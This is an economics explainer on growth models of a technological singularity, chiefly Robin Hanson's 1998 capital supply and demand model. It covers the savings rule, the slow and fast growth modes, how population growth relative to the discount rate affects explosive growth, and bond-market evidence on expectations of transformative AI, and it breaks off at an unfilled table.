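# Economic growth models of a technological singularity, and the role of population growth relative to the discount rate

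## What explosive growth means and the terms growth models use

To economists, a technological singularity is a period in which new technology makes the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. The idea predates economic models of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists use growth models to study the narrower question of how fast output can rise, given how much people save, what their savings earn, how quickly the population grows and where new ideas come from.

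In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found that very fast growth is possible in principle but needs several conditions. One is that population must not grow at close to the rate at which people discount the future. It takes some algebra, and a handful of terms, to settle whether faster population growth would rule out explosive growth or only move the economy to a different solution of the same equations.

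### Three claims under one word

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including the arrival of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events. Three claims about growth need separating, because evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest claim is that output will grow at a much higher rate than today's and that the rate will then hold steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the present pace. Compounding makes the difference larger than it sounds:

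| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | about 34 million times |

For comparison, Hanson noted in 1998 that computing power had doubled roughly every two years for half a century, or about 41% growth a year. So at least one technology has grown at an explosive pace for decades, but the value of what an economy produces with computers has risen far more slowly.

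A stronger claim is that the growth rate itself keeps rising, which economists call super-exponential growth. If growth is 3% now and the rate doubles every 20 years, it passes 30% after about 66 years and keeps climbing, but both the rate and the level of output remain finite at every date. If growth instead jumps from 3% to 30% and stays there, the economy grows exponentially after the jump.

Historical estimates give this claim some support. In those Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. But output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up, and this record, though shorter, is much better measured.

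The strongest claim is a finite-time singularity, a path on which output reaches infinity at a definite date. This happens when the growth rate rises in step with output. Let output be 1 today and growing at 3%, and let the growth rate always be 3% times the level of output, so that an economy twice as large grows at 6%. Output then follows

output = 1 / (1 − 0.03t)

where t is the number of years from now. It reaches 2 after 16.7 years, 4 after 25 and 8 after 29.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the doublings pile up against a wall at 33.3 years.

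Sandberg discusses the general form of this equation, applied to knowledge, in which the yearly increase in X is proportional to X raised to a power φ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, which depends heavily on how far φ exceeds 1. With 3% growth today, φ = 2 puts the singularity 33 years away, φ = 1.5 puts it 67 years away, and φ = 1.1 puts it 333 years away. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve of this family to world output since 10,000 BCE, and extrapolating it gave infinite output by 2047. A modest error in the exponent would move that date a long way.

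Nobody expects output to become infinite, so some growth theorists reject models that predict it and choose equations that cannot. Sandberg objects that a model can describe growth well for decades even if it fails before the date when output would become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that some change of regime is approaching. The worked example supports his objection, because growth reaches 30% in year 30, when output is only ten times today's. The economy could therefore grow explosively and still stop well short of anything impossible. But if some limit outside the model has to take effect, the equation does not rule out its doing so at 5% growth instead of 500%.

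### Capital, saving and return

Capital, in Hanson's usage, is anything that helps to make things people want. It includes machines and buildings, and also skills: a concert is a product and the musician's training is capital. People can use capital to make consumer goods or to make more capital. The savings fraction is the share of capital at work on making more capital, and the return is the rate at which that share produces new capital each year. Imagine an economy of 100 machines that sets 30 of them to building machines. If it has 103 machines a year later, after replacing those that wore out, its savings fraction is 30% and the return on the invested machines is 10%. (National statistics usually report saving as a share of income, which is a different number.)

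Savers care about the market return, r, which is what an investor earns after inflation. It can differ from the investment's return to society, because other people may copy a new technique without paying for it. Hanson also distinguishes r from the interest rate on a riskless loan, so the yield on a safe government bond is the wrong number to compare with r.

The discount rate, p, is how much less savers value well-being for each year it is delayed. Hanson sets it at 3% on evolutionary grounds. He argues that because a child carries half of a parent's genes, natural selection should have produced parents who value resources for a child one generation ahead about half as much as resources for themselves now. A rate of 3% halves value in 23 years, roughly a generation.

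Risk aversion, *a*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about *a*%. Hanson sets *a* = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The parameter is called risk aversion because it also determines attitudes to gambles, but growth models use it mainly to compare a poorer present with a richer future.

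Population grows at an annual rate n and consumption per person at an annual rate g, so total consumption grows at g + n.

### Why faster growth needs a higher return

Take a person who consumes 100 units this year and expects to consume 102 next year, so that g is 2%. With a = 1, one more unit is worth 1/100 to her now and 1/102 next year. If she gives up a unit today, she needs 1.02 units next year merely to make up for being richer then. She also discounts next year's well-being by 3%, so she needs 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506 units, a return of just over 5%. For any values of the three quantities the same reasoning gives

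1 + r = (1 + p) × (1 + g)^a

and when the rates are small this is very nearly

r = p + a*g.

The short form is exact if all the rates compound continuously, as they do in Hanson's model. His standard values of p = 3%, a = 1 and g = 2% give r = 5%.

If consumption per person instead grows at 30%, our saver expects 130 units next year, and a unit then is worth 1/130 to her. She will give up a unit today only for at least 1.30 × 1.03 = 1.339 units next year, a return of about 34%, or 33% by the short form. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so they will save only if the return on investment is very high.

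The speed of growth determines whether the discount rate or risk aversion, a, matters more. At g = 30%, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1% lowers the required return only from 33% to 31%, but raising a from 1 to 2 increases it from 33% to 63%. At today's growth, the same rise in a increases the return from 5% to 7%. People who disagree about risk aversion, a difference that hardly shows in present data, may therefore disagree about whether savers would accept explosive growth at all.

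The rule holds because of how savers behave. Suppose investments pay 10% while consumption per person grows at 2%. Everyone gains by consuming less now and more later, and as people do so, their consumption grows faster until g reaches 7% and the rule holds again. This assumes that investments still pay 10% after all the extra saving. Whether they do depends on technology, which Hanson's full model covers with additional equations. The rule alone gives the rate of return that explosive growth requires, but doesn't show whether any technology can provide it. Hanson also used the rule to infer past returns from past growth. He got 3.0% for 1750, when consumption per person was hardly growing, and 5.0% for 1995, and he judged these figures roughly reasonable. This is a weak check because he assumed the values of p and a.

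Population growth does not appear in the rule because a saver compares only her own consumption now with her own consumption later. If total output grew at 30% because population grew at 28% and consumption per person at 2%, the required return would still be 5%. The rule alone does not determine whether savers could hold a coherent plan in such an economy.

### Where growth comes from in the models

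The oldest family of growth models takes the paths of technology and the number of workers as given, and calculates how much capital people accumulate. Capital alone cannot sustain growth in these models because it has diminishing returns. Once every worker has a machine to run, another machine adds little. In the long run, output per person grows exactly as fast as technology, and a higher saving rate makes people richer but does not permanently raise the growth rate. Davidson examined papers that project world output to 2100, and found that most of those forecasting steady growth use models of this kind, typically with technology advancing at a constant rate. Their forecasts are not evidence against explosive growth, because steady growth is an input to the models.

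In a second family of models, accumulating capital drives growth. This requires that returns to capital do not diminish, either because "capital" includes skills and know-how or because machines can do the work of people. Suppose each 100 units of capital yield 40 units of output a year, people reinvest a fifth of output, and 5 units of capital wear out. Capital then grows by 8 − 5 = 3 units, or 3% a year, as long as those numbers hold. For capital to grow 30% a year, the same 100 units would have to yield 175 units of output, or people would have to reinvest seven eighths of their output. Hanson's model belongs to this family and treats machines, skills and research as one kind of capital. Constant returns give steady growth, whether fast or slow. Growth keeps accelerating only if something else improves as capital accumulates.

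In models of research, growth depends on the stock of ideas. People produce ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people, who produced more ideas. Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to this loop and says it broke in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then the number of researchers has grown exponentially while output per person has grown at a steady rate, which suggests that each advance takes more effort than the last. In these models, when growth in the number of researchers slows, so does growth in output per person. Population growth is one source of explosive growth here, although it appears to be an obstacle in Hanson's algebra.

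### World growth now

The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF expects 3.4% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). India, the fastest-growing major economy, should grow by 7% this year, less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. The IMF credits the artificial intelligence (AI) boom with offsetting the damage from more expensive oil and gas.

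World population grew by 0.96% in 2024, according to World Bank data republished by the St. Louis Federal Reserve (FRED, *Population Growth for World*). The United Nations projects growth of 0.83% in 2026, falling to 0.5% by 2046 (summarized in StatisticsTimes, *World population*, 2026). Subtracting population growth from output growth leaves growth of about 2.3% to 2.6% per person. If consumption grows as fast as output, the savings rule with Hanson's preferences gives a required return of 5.3% to 5.6%.

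Total growth is thus close to the 3.4% that Hanson started from in 1998, but less of it comes from population growth. Population growth has fallen from the 1.4% a year he used to less than 1%, even further below his 3% discount rate. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average of less than 0.4% a year, and then slowly fall. On these projections, human births will not raise n anywhere near p this century.

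## Hanson's 1998 model of capital supply and demand

The savings rule, r = p + a × g, leaves open what return technology can provide and how much people will save. Hanson answers both by treating investment as a market in which savers supply capital and investment projects demand it. Four equations describe where the two meet:

- Supply of capital: r = p + a × g
- Demand for capital: A = A(s)
- Rental: r = i × A
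- Accounting: g + n = s × A

The demand equation only defines a function, A(s). Suppose the investment projects that current technology allows are funded in order, from most to least productive, until a fraction s of the world's capital is in use. A(s) is the yearly return on the last project funded, counting gains to everyone. At any one time, A(s) falls as s rises because the more productive projects are funded first.

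The rental equation splits that return between the investor and everyone else. If i is 50% and a project adds 10 units of capital for every 100 invested, the investor gets 5 and the other 5 go to people who copied the technique or otherwise benefited. If i is above 100%, investors gain partly at other people's expense, as when a firm spends mainly on luring away a rival's customers.

In the accounting equation, the growth rate of capital is the fraction of capital used to make more capital, multiplied by the rate at which that fraction produces it. Hanson estimated that in 1995 the fraction was 34% and the rate was 10% a year, so the whole stock grew by 3.4% a year. Consumption per person was growing at 2% and population at 1.4%, so total consumption was also growing at about 3.4%. The equation assumes that the savings fraction changes slowly, so that capital and consumption grow at about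 the same rate.

### From four equations to one

The accounting equation gives growth per person as g = s × A − n. Putting that into the supply equation gives

r = p + a × s × A − a × n.

By the rental equation r is also i × A, so

i × A = p + a × s × A − a × n.

Collecting the terms in A on the left gives (i − a × s) × A = p − a × n, and therefore

A = (p − a × n) / (i − a × s).

This is the capital supply curve, which gives the total return at which savers will devote a fraction s of capital to making more capital. The economy settles where the supply curve crosses the demand curve A(s). Hanson's 1995 values are consistent with this, since (3% − 1.4%) / (0.50 − 0.34) = 10%.

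Population growth does not appear in the savings rule, but faster population growth still lowers the supply curve. For a given growth rate of the capital stock, it means slower growth per person, and savers who expect to get richer only slowly will accept a lower return.

Substituting A back into the accounting equation gives growth per person:

g = (s × p − i × n) / (i − a × s).

With the 1995 values this is 2%, as it should be. Hanson's appendix has a different formula, g = s × (p − n) / (i − a × s), which gives 3.4% for the same inputs. That is total growth, g + n, so he seems to have dropped a term. The discrepancy does not affect his main conclusion, because both expressions grow without limit as s approaches i/a from below. He also prints the condition for his supply curve as p < a × n, but his own values (p = 3%, a × n = 1.4%) and the shape he draws require p > a × n. If a × n exceeds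 p, a positive return requires s above i/a, and that case needs separate treatment.

### The slow mode and the fast mode

Multiplying the supply curve by i turns it into a formula for the market return:

r = (p − a × n) / (1 − a × s/i).

Savings now appear only as the ratio s/i, which is why Hanson tracks that ratio instead of s itself. With his standard values, and population growing at 1.4%, the curve looks like this:

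| s/i | Market return (r) | Growth per person (g) | Total growth (g + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | −1.4% | 0% |
| 25% | 2.1% | −0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 68% (1995) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% | 14.4% |
| 95% | 32% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% | 158.4% |

The required return rises by only 1.6 percentage points over the first half of the range, but it rises from 16% to infinity over the last tenth. Hanson calls the flat part of the curve the slow growth mode and the steep part the fast growth mode. The curve bends continuously from one to the other, and the world of 1995 was on the part where it had begun to bend.

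Better technology affects growth differently in the two modes. Suppose i is 50% and the return on the last project funded doubles from 6% to 12%. Savings rise from 23% of capital to 37%, and total growth rises from 1.4% to 4.4%. Much of the extra growth comes from extra saving. If the return instead doubles from 60% to 120%, savings rise only from 47.3% to 48.7%, and growth roughly doubles, from 28% to 58%. People are already saving nearly as much as they ever will, so growth depends almost entirely on the return that technology provides.

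Savers' preferences limit how much they save. When growth is very fast, p and n are small beside the other terms, so the supply equation is roughly r = a × g and the accounting equation is roughly g = s × A. Since r is also i × A, these equations are consistent only if s is close to i/a. With logarithmic utility and investors who keep half of what their projects produce, the limit is half of all capital. Savers who expected to be vastly richer in a few years would not save more than that, however good the projects were.

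### Races to be first

The demand curve starts high because the best projects in the world pay far more than 5%. Hanson thinks that, because of competition, a technology that made those projects even better could not produce fast growth without moving the economy along the supply curve.

A project might return 5% if started in 2030, 10% in 2040 and 20% in 2050, because technology keeps improving and the market keeps growing. Someone with an exclusive right to it would wait. But few investors have exclusive rights to untried projects, and entering a market long after a rival is often not worthwhile. If the market return is 5%, somebody will start the project in 2030, because anyone who waits for 10% will find that a rival has already entered. The project then earns about the market return, and competition to start first has eliminated the gain from waiting.

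Hanson's example is Microsoft, whose control of personal computer operating systems gave it access to very attractive investments in the 1990s. But companies had earlier competed for that position in an open contest, and the prospect of winning made them spend more. The average return across winners and losers, over the whole contest, could have been ordinary.

So in the slow mode the height of the demand curve matters little and its width matters a great deal. A made-up demand curve shows how much. Let there be enough projects to occupy 30% of the world's capital, with returns falling evenly from 100% a year on the best to zero on the worst. Using Hanson's preferences, i = 50% and n = 1.4%:

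| Change in technology | Savings fraction | Return on last project | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Every project pays twice as much | 28.9% | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Half as many projects again, paying the same range of returns | 38.7% | 14.1% | 5.5% |

Doubling the productivity of everything adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, but a 50% increase in the number of things worth doing adds 3.5 percentage points. An invention that barely changes the return on the least profitable project that still gets funded may do very little for growth, even if it makes a few industries enormously productive.

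The argument depends on investors foreseeing the opportunity. A breakthrough that surprised everyone would leave no time for a race, and its first owners would earn more than the market rate for a while. The argument also depends on long-term property rights being weak, because patents, land titles and mining concessions let their holders wait. Hanson acknowledges this, saying that stronger rights work like a lower value of i in his equations, and that i then varies more with s. He does not estimate how much of the world's investment takes place under such rights.

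### The conditions for explosive growth

Hanson derives three requirements for growth per person far above the discount rate:

- i must be below a, which with logarithmic utility means that investment must on balance benefit people other than the investor.
- s must be close to i/a.
- A(i/a), the return on the last project funded when savings are at that level, must be far above p.

The requirement on i exists because nobody can devote more than 100% of capital to making capital. If i were 120% and a were 1, the steep part of the supply curve would lie near s = 120%, which is out of reach. With Hanson's other values, total growth would then stop at 8% even in an economy that consumed almost nothing. So on this model, a world could not grow explosively if most investment went into rivalry, where each side's gain is largely the other's loss.

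In Hanson's equations, the requirement on s is largely a consequence of meeting the requirement for a high return, because a very high return brings s close to i/a, provided that i is below a. For example, if i is 50% and technology offers 64% on the last project whatever the level of saving, savers choose s = 47.5%. Hanson describes the requirement on s as a matter of careful balance, which makes it sound as if the world would need luck to meet it, but the equations don't support that reading.

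The remaining condition, which Hanson considers the hardest to meet, is a higher return on the worst project in the world that still gets funded. This return would have to rise more than sixfold from his 1995 estimate of 10%. He doubts that any single technology could raise it that much quickly, because whatever the technology failed to improve would limit the gains. He allows that all new technologies together might do it over many decades.

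He adds that the supply curve has the shape he draws only if population growth stays below twice its 1998 rate of 1.4%. Doubling that rate to 2.8% would bring it just under his 3% discount rate and reduce p − n from 1.6 points to 0.2. At s/i = 95%, the market return would then be 4%, compared with 32% in the table above. This comparison holds the savings fraction fixed, but the fraction would change in an economy with a better technology. Current population growth of 0.85% easily meets the condition, since it could triple and still be below 3%.

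### The forecast for 2150

To see how far along the curve the world had come, Hanson worked backwards from historical growth. Since s = (g + n)/A and i = r/A, the ratio of the two does not depend on A:

s/i = (g + n) / (p + a × g).

Hanson therefore needs only growth rates and his assumed preferences to make his estimates. The table gives these estimates, with a row added for today. The last two columns also assume that i is 50%, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary.

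| Year | Nations in data | g | n | r | s/i | A | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% | 9% | 25% |
| 1995 | 100+ | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 (added) | – | 2.0% | 0.85% | 5.0% | 57% | 10% | 28.5% |

The ratio doubled from 34% in 1825 to 68% in 1995, a rise of 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 100% after another 160 years, in 2155. Hanson rounded this to "near the year 2150" and concluded that explosive growth might come in about a century and a half if historical trends continued.

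Because the supply curve bends upward, a straight-line rise in s/i implies growth that accelerates without limit. If population growth had stayed at 1.4%, Hanson's line would have put growth per person at 3.2% by 2026, 5% by 2055, 13% by 2105 and 29% by 2130. The line ends in a finite-time singularity, but the model's four equations don't require the ratio to rise linearly.

In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the trend rests on three data points once the very crude figure for 1750 is set aside, and asked about the margins of error. He added that people may also have saved more over time because saving became safer. In 1750 a monarch might seize a person's savings, or the saver might die of plague before they could use them. Hanson did not dispute the criticism. He replied that he had offered the extrapolation mainly to show readers roughly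 where the world had been within the model, and that he did not expect finer data to support a straight line.

A further problem is that part of the ratio's historical rise came from faster population growth, not from people getting richer faster. Had population growth stayed at its 1750 rate of 0.4%, the ratio for 1995 would have been 2.4/5 = 48%, so faster population growth accounts for roughly 20 of the 55 points gained between 1750 and 1995. The problem has grown since 1998 because population growth has slowed. With g still at 2% and n at 0.85%, close to the United Nations figure for 2026, the ratio is 2.85/5 = 57%, whereas Hanson's line would put it at 74% by now. Using the latest estimates of world output in place of his 2% gives 59% to 63%, still below the 1995 figure.

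These figures do not support the date near 2150. A line from the 1825 ratio through today's 57% reaches 100% around 2400, one from 1905 reaches it after 2700, and one from 1995 slopes downward. If population stops growing in the 2080s, as the United Nations projects, and consumption per person still grows at 2%, the ratio will be 40%, lower than in 1905.

Slower population growth has moved the economy back along the curve, but it has not made explosive growth much harder. With i at 50%, total growth of 30% needs a total return of 63% when n = 1.4% and 64% when n = 0.85%. The ratio is calculated from growth rates, so it describes how the economy is growing and does not independently measure what technology could do.

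### Testing the savings rule against interest rates

All of these calculations depend on people behaving as the supply equation describes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested a version of the equation on bond markets. If faster growth means higher interest rates, then long-term rates should show whether investors expect AI to cause explosive growth.

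Their rule is the same as Hanson's except that r is the real interest rate on a safe bond. With a discount rate of 1% and a = 1, per-person growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of human extinction would also push rates up, since people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save. One could therefore not tell from a high rate whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction.

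Earlier researchers mostly estimated real interest rates by taking ordinary bond yields and subtracting a forecast of inflation based on past inflation. Several found only a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues argue that such forecasts are poor, and they use two better measures. One is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which is already a real rate because the bonds' payments rise with prices. The American data for these bonds start only in 1999, and the British data in 1985. The other measure subtracts professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from ordinary ten-year yields, using surveys that cover 89 countries. Chow and colleagues adjust both measures for the risk of government default and compare them with the growth that forecasters expected over the same ten years.

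The slopes below show how many points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth. In Hanson's notation they are estimates of a. Each range covers two results, one for expected consumption and one for expected output.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
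| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

Every slope is positive, and the estimates based on changes, which the three economists trust more, average 0.53. These results support the direction of the savings rule, but changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. In a separate comparison of the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But those periods overlap, and the four economies tend to rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent observations than appear in the charts.

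If a were 0.53 instead of 1 in Hanson's model, the market return needed for 30% growth per person would fall from 33% to 19%. But the limit on saving, i/a, would rise from 50% of capital to 94%, and i would only just meet the condition of being below a. Total growth of 30% would require people to put about 81% of capital into making more capital, up from 47%. I would not put much weight on these numbers, because errors in measuring expected growth tend to pull such a slope toward zero. Chow and colleagues do not put much weight on any one estimate of the slope either.

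The rule for a single long-lived saver does not include population growth. But population growth affects interest rates in models where separate generations save for their own old age, and in models where people care about their descendants less than about themselves. In the second kind of model, faster population growth raises the rate. If real savers also care less about their descendants, n belongs in the supply equation as well as the accounting one, and Hanson's curve understates the return savers need when population grows quickly.

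Other objections concern whether explosive growth would raise safe interest rates at all. People who think AI might make them either rich or destitute will save as a precaution, which pushes rates down. Another objection, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues themselves describe a case in which growth consists largely of new goods, so an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, which would remove the reason to save less. The same would happen if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. In Hanson's terms, either case would mean a much lower value of a.

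The economist Caleb Maresca models an economy where people differ in what they own. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors earn on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This undermines bond yields as a signal of explosive growth, but it does less damage to Hanson, whose r is the return on investment in general and not on safe bonds. In Maresca's model, the return on risky capital is above 20%. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), the expectation of AI alone could instead push interest rates up well before AI arrives, because households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

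Bond prices have moved in the opposite direction to the one the simple rule implies. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the savings rule with a = 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made investors less worried about an extreme outcome such as extinction.

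Andrews and Farboodi find those effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, hurt the people who hold safe bonds, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also small, with thirty dates, and some results lose statistical significance when two or three dates are left out. Still, the study makes it hard to draw conclusions about growth from any single movement in yields.

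### Long-term real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed issuing them in 2010, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The yield was slightly higher in mid-July, at 3.05%. But according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), yields on these bonds peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, when investors were not pricing in growth of 30% a year.

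Ordinary 30-year yields, which include compensation for inflation, rose further in the autumn. They reached 5.69% at the start of October (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026) but had fallen back to 5.43% by mid-month (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026).

Expected growth is only one cause of the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and the larger part to inflation and government deficits. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise across major economies to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields also jumped after the American tariff announcement and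 again after the start of the US-Iran war.

In the online essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low 30- to 50-year rates meant either that explosive growth was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly wrong. Halperin took a similar view in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He said that rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and that markets were not predicting 30% growth with any strong confidence.

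How much confidence the yields do exclude can be worked out from the savings rule. Suppose that growth is ordinary for 15 years, and that there is then some chance of consumption per person growing at 30% a year. With the preferences Chow and colleagues use, the yearly rate is 2% under ordinary growth and 31% under explosive growth. The yield on a 30-year bond depends on the chance investors give to the explosion:

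| Chance of 30% growth from year 15 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

The bond's yield rises only slightly unless savers are nearly certain of explosive growth. The bond's payment is worth almost nothing to a saver in the explosive world, so a 25% chance of that world lowers the bond's price today by about a quarter. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about one percentage point to the yield.

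A real yield of 3% would therefore fit a one-in-four chance of explosive growth starting around 2041. It would fit a zero chance equally well if ordinary growth per person is 2% instead of 1%, because the rule then gives 3% from ordinary growth alone. Present yields are good evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth within 15 years as a near-certainty, but they are consistent with both a modest probability and zero.

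## Does population growth above the discount rate prevent explosive growth?

Hanson's 1998 paper makes fast growth conditional on limited population growth in two places. In the main text, new technologies can bring fast growth only if, among other things, "we don't double population growth rates", which at the time meant keeping them below 2.8% a year. In the appendix, very fast growth requires the savings fraction s to be close to i/a "without" population growth n being close to the discount rate p. Both conditions seem to imply that an economy whose population grew at about the discount rate would grow slowly.

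In his equations, growth per person can be just as fast when n exceeds p/a, which equals p when utility is logarithmic. The solutions then have s above i/a instead of below it. The growth rate depends on how many good projects remain when people already invest a fraction i/a of all capital. Faster population growth makes almost no difference if good projects are plentiful, but one extra percentage point can cut growth per person from 30% to 2% if they run out just short of i/a. These results use only the four equations, which don't include a check that the total value of a saver's plan is finite.

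### The algebra behind the claim

The claim comes from a formula for growth per person, which Hanson prints as

g = s × (p − n) / (i − a × s).

Growth becomes fast because the fraction's denominator goes to zero as s approaches i/a. But if n is close to p, the numerator is also close to zero, which is presumably why Hanson excludes that case.

This is the misprinted formula, which gives total growth when a = 1. For any other value of a it gives neither total growth nor growth per person. The correct version is

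g = (p × s − i × n) / (i − a × s).

The copy on Hanson's website has the same misprint and the reversed condition on p and a × n. The value of p has to be above a × n because otherwise the supply curve gives a negative return when s is below i/a. For example, if p = 3%, a = 1, n = 5%, i = 50% and s = 25%, the total return is −2% / 0.25, or −8%.

A return of −8% is consistent with what savers would accept, because they would expect to become poorer. If a quarter of capital earned −8%, total consumption would shrink by 2% a year and consumption per person by 7%. People who expect to be 7% poorer next year will accept a return of 3% − 7% = −4%, which is what investors get if they keep half of −8%. So when a × n exceeds p, the economy can settle at a savings fraction below i/a only if the last project it funds loses capital.

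Correcting the formula is not enough to show what is wrong with the claim. Set n equal to p, with a = 1. The printed formula then gives growth of zero at every savings fraction except s = i, and the corrected formula gives −3%. Either result seems to confirm that growth cannot be fast. But at s = i both formulas become zero divided by zero, and one has to go back to the line before the division:

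A × (i − a × s) = p − a × n.

When a × n equals p, the right-hand side is zero, so either A is zero, which is the case the formulas describe, or s equals i/a. If s equals i/a, the equation holds for any value of A, including very high ones. Dividing by (i − a × s) removes this second solution, in which growth can be fast.

### What population growth changes

There is a way to find growth per person without dividing by anything that might be zero. By the supply and rental equations, i × A = p + a × g, so

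g = (i × A − p) / a.

Neither population growth, n, nor s appears in the equation for growth in consumption per person. If the last funded project returns 10% a year and investors keep half of that, consumption per person grows at 2% a year whether the population is shrinking or doubling every 14 years. For consumption per person to grow at 30% a year, that project would have to return 66%, with investors still keeping half, again regardless of population growth.

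Population growth enters through the accounting equation, which can be written as s = (g + n) / A. Capital has to grow fast enough to equip the additional people and also to make everyone richer. Suppose that technology is so broadly useful that the last project pays 66% however much people invest. With Hanson's preferences and i at 50%:

| Population growth (n) | Savings fraction (s) | Growth per person (g) | Total growth (g + n) |
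|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.85% (2026) | 46.7% | 30% | 30.9% |
| 3% | 50.0% | 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 60.6% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 30% | 50% |
| 36% | 100% | 30% | 66% |

The equations behave normally at 3% and reach a limit only at 36%, where people would have to invest all their capital and consume nothing.

At a given savings fraction, faster population growth slows the growth of capital per person, which lowers the return savers require and leads them to save more. Suppose population growth rose from 0.85% to 10% and the savings fraction stayed at 46.7%. Capital would still grow at about 31% a year, but capital per person would grow at only 21%. Savers who expected their consumption to rise by 21% would require a return of 24%, but the market would pay 33%, so the savings rule would no longer hold. It holds again only when 60.6% of capital goes into making capital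 and growth per person is back at 30%.

When population growth doubles from 1.4% to 2.8%, the market return on Hanson's supply curve falls from 32% to 4%. The curve gives the return that savers require, so a lower figure means that capital has become cheaper. If technology still offers a 64% return on the last project, saving rises from 47.5% to 49.7% of capital, and consumption per person grows at 29% in both cases.

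In this model, faster population growth can therefore reduce growth per person only by raising savings, with the extra savings going into worse projects. The size of the effect depends on the slope of the demand curve A(s).

### Savings on either side of i/a

Substituting the expression for g into s = (g + n) / A gives the savings fraction directly:

s = i/a + (n − p/a) / A.

If n is below p/a, the last term is negative and s lies below i/a. This is the first branch, where Hanson places the world economy. If n is above p/a, s lies above i/a, on the second branch. If the two are equal, s is exactly i/a whatever the return, and the demand curve alone determines A. A higher return brings s closer to i/a from either side:

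| Population growth | s if A = 10% | s if A = 66% | s if A = 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
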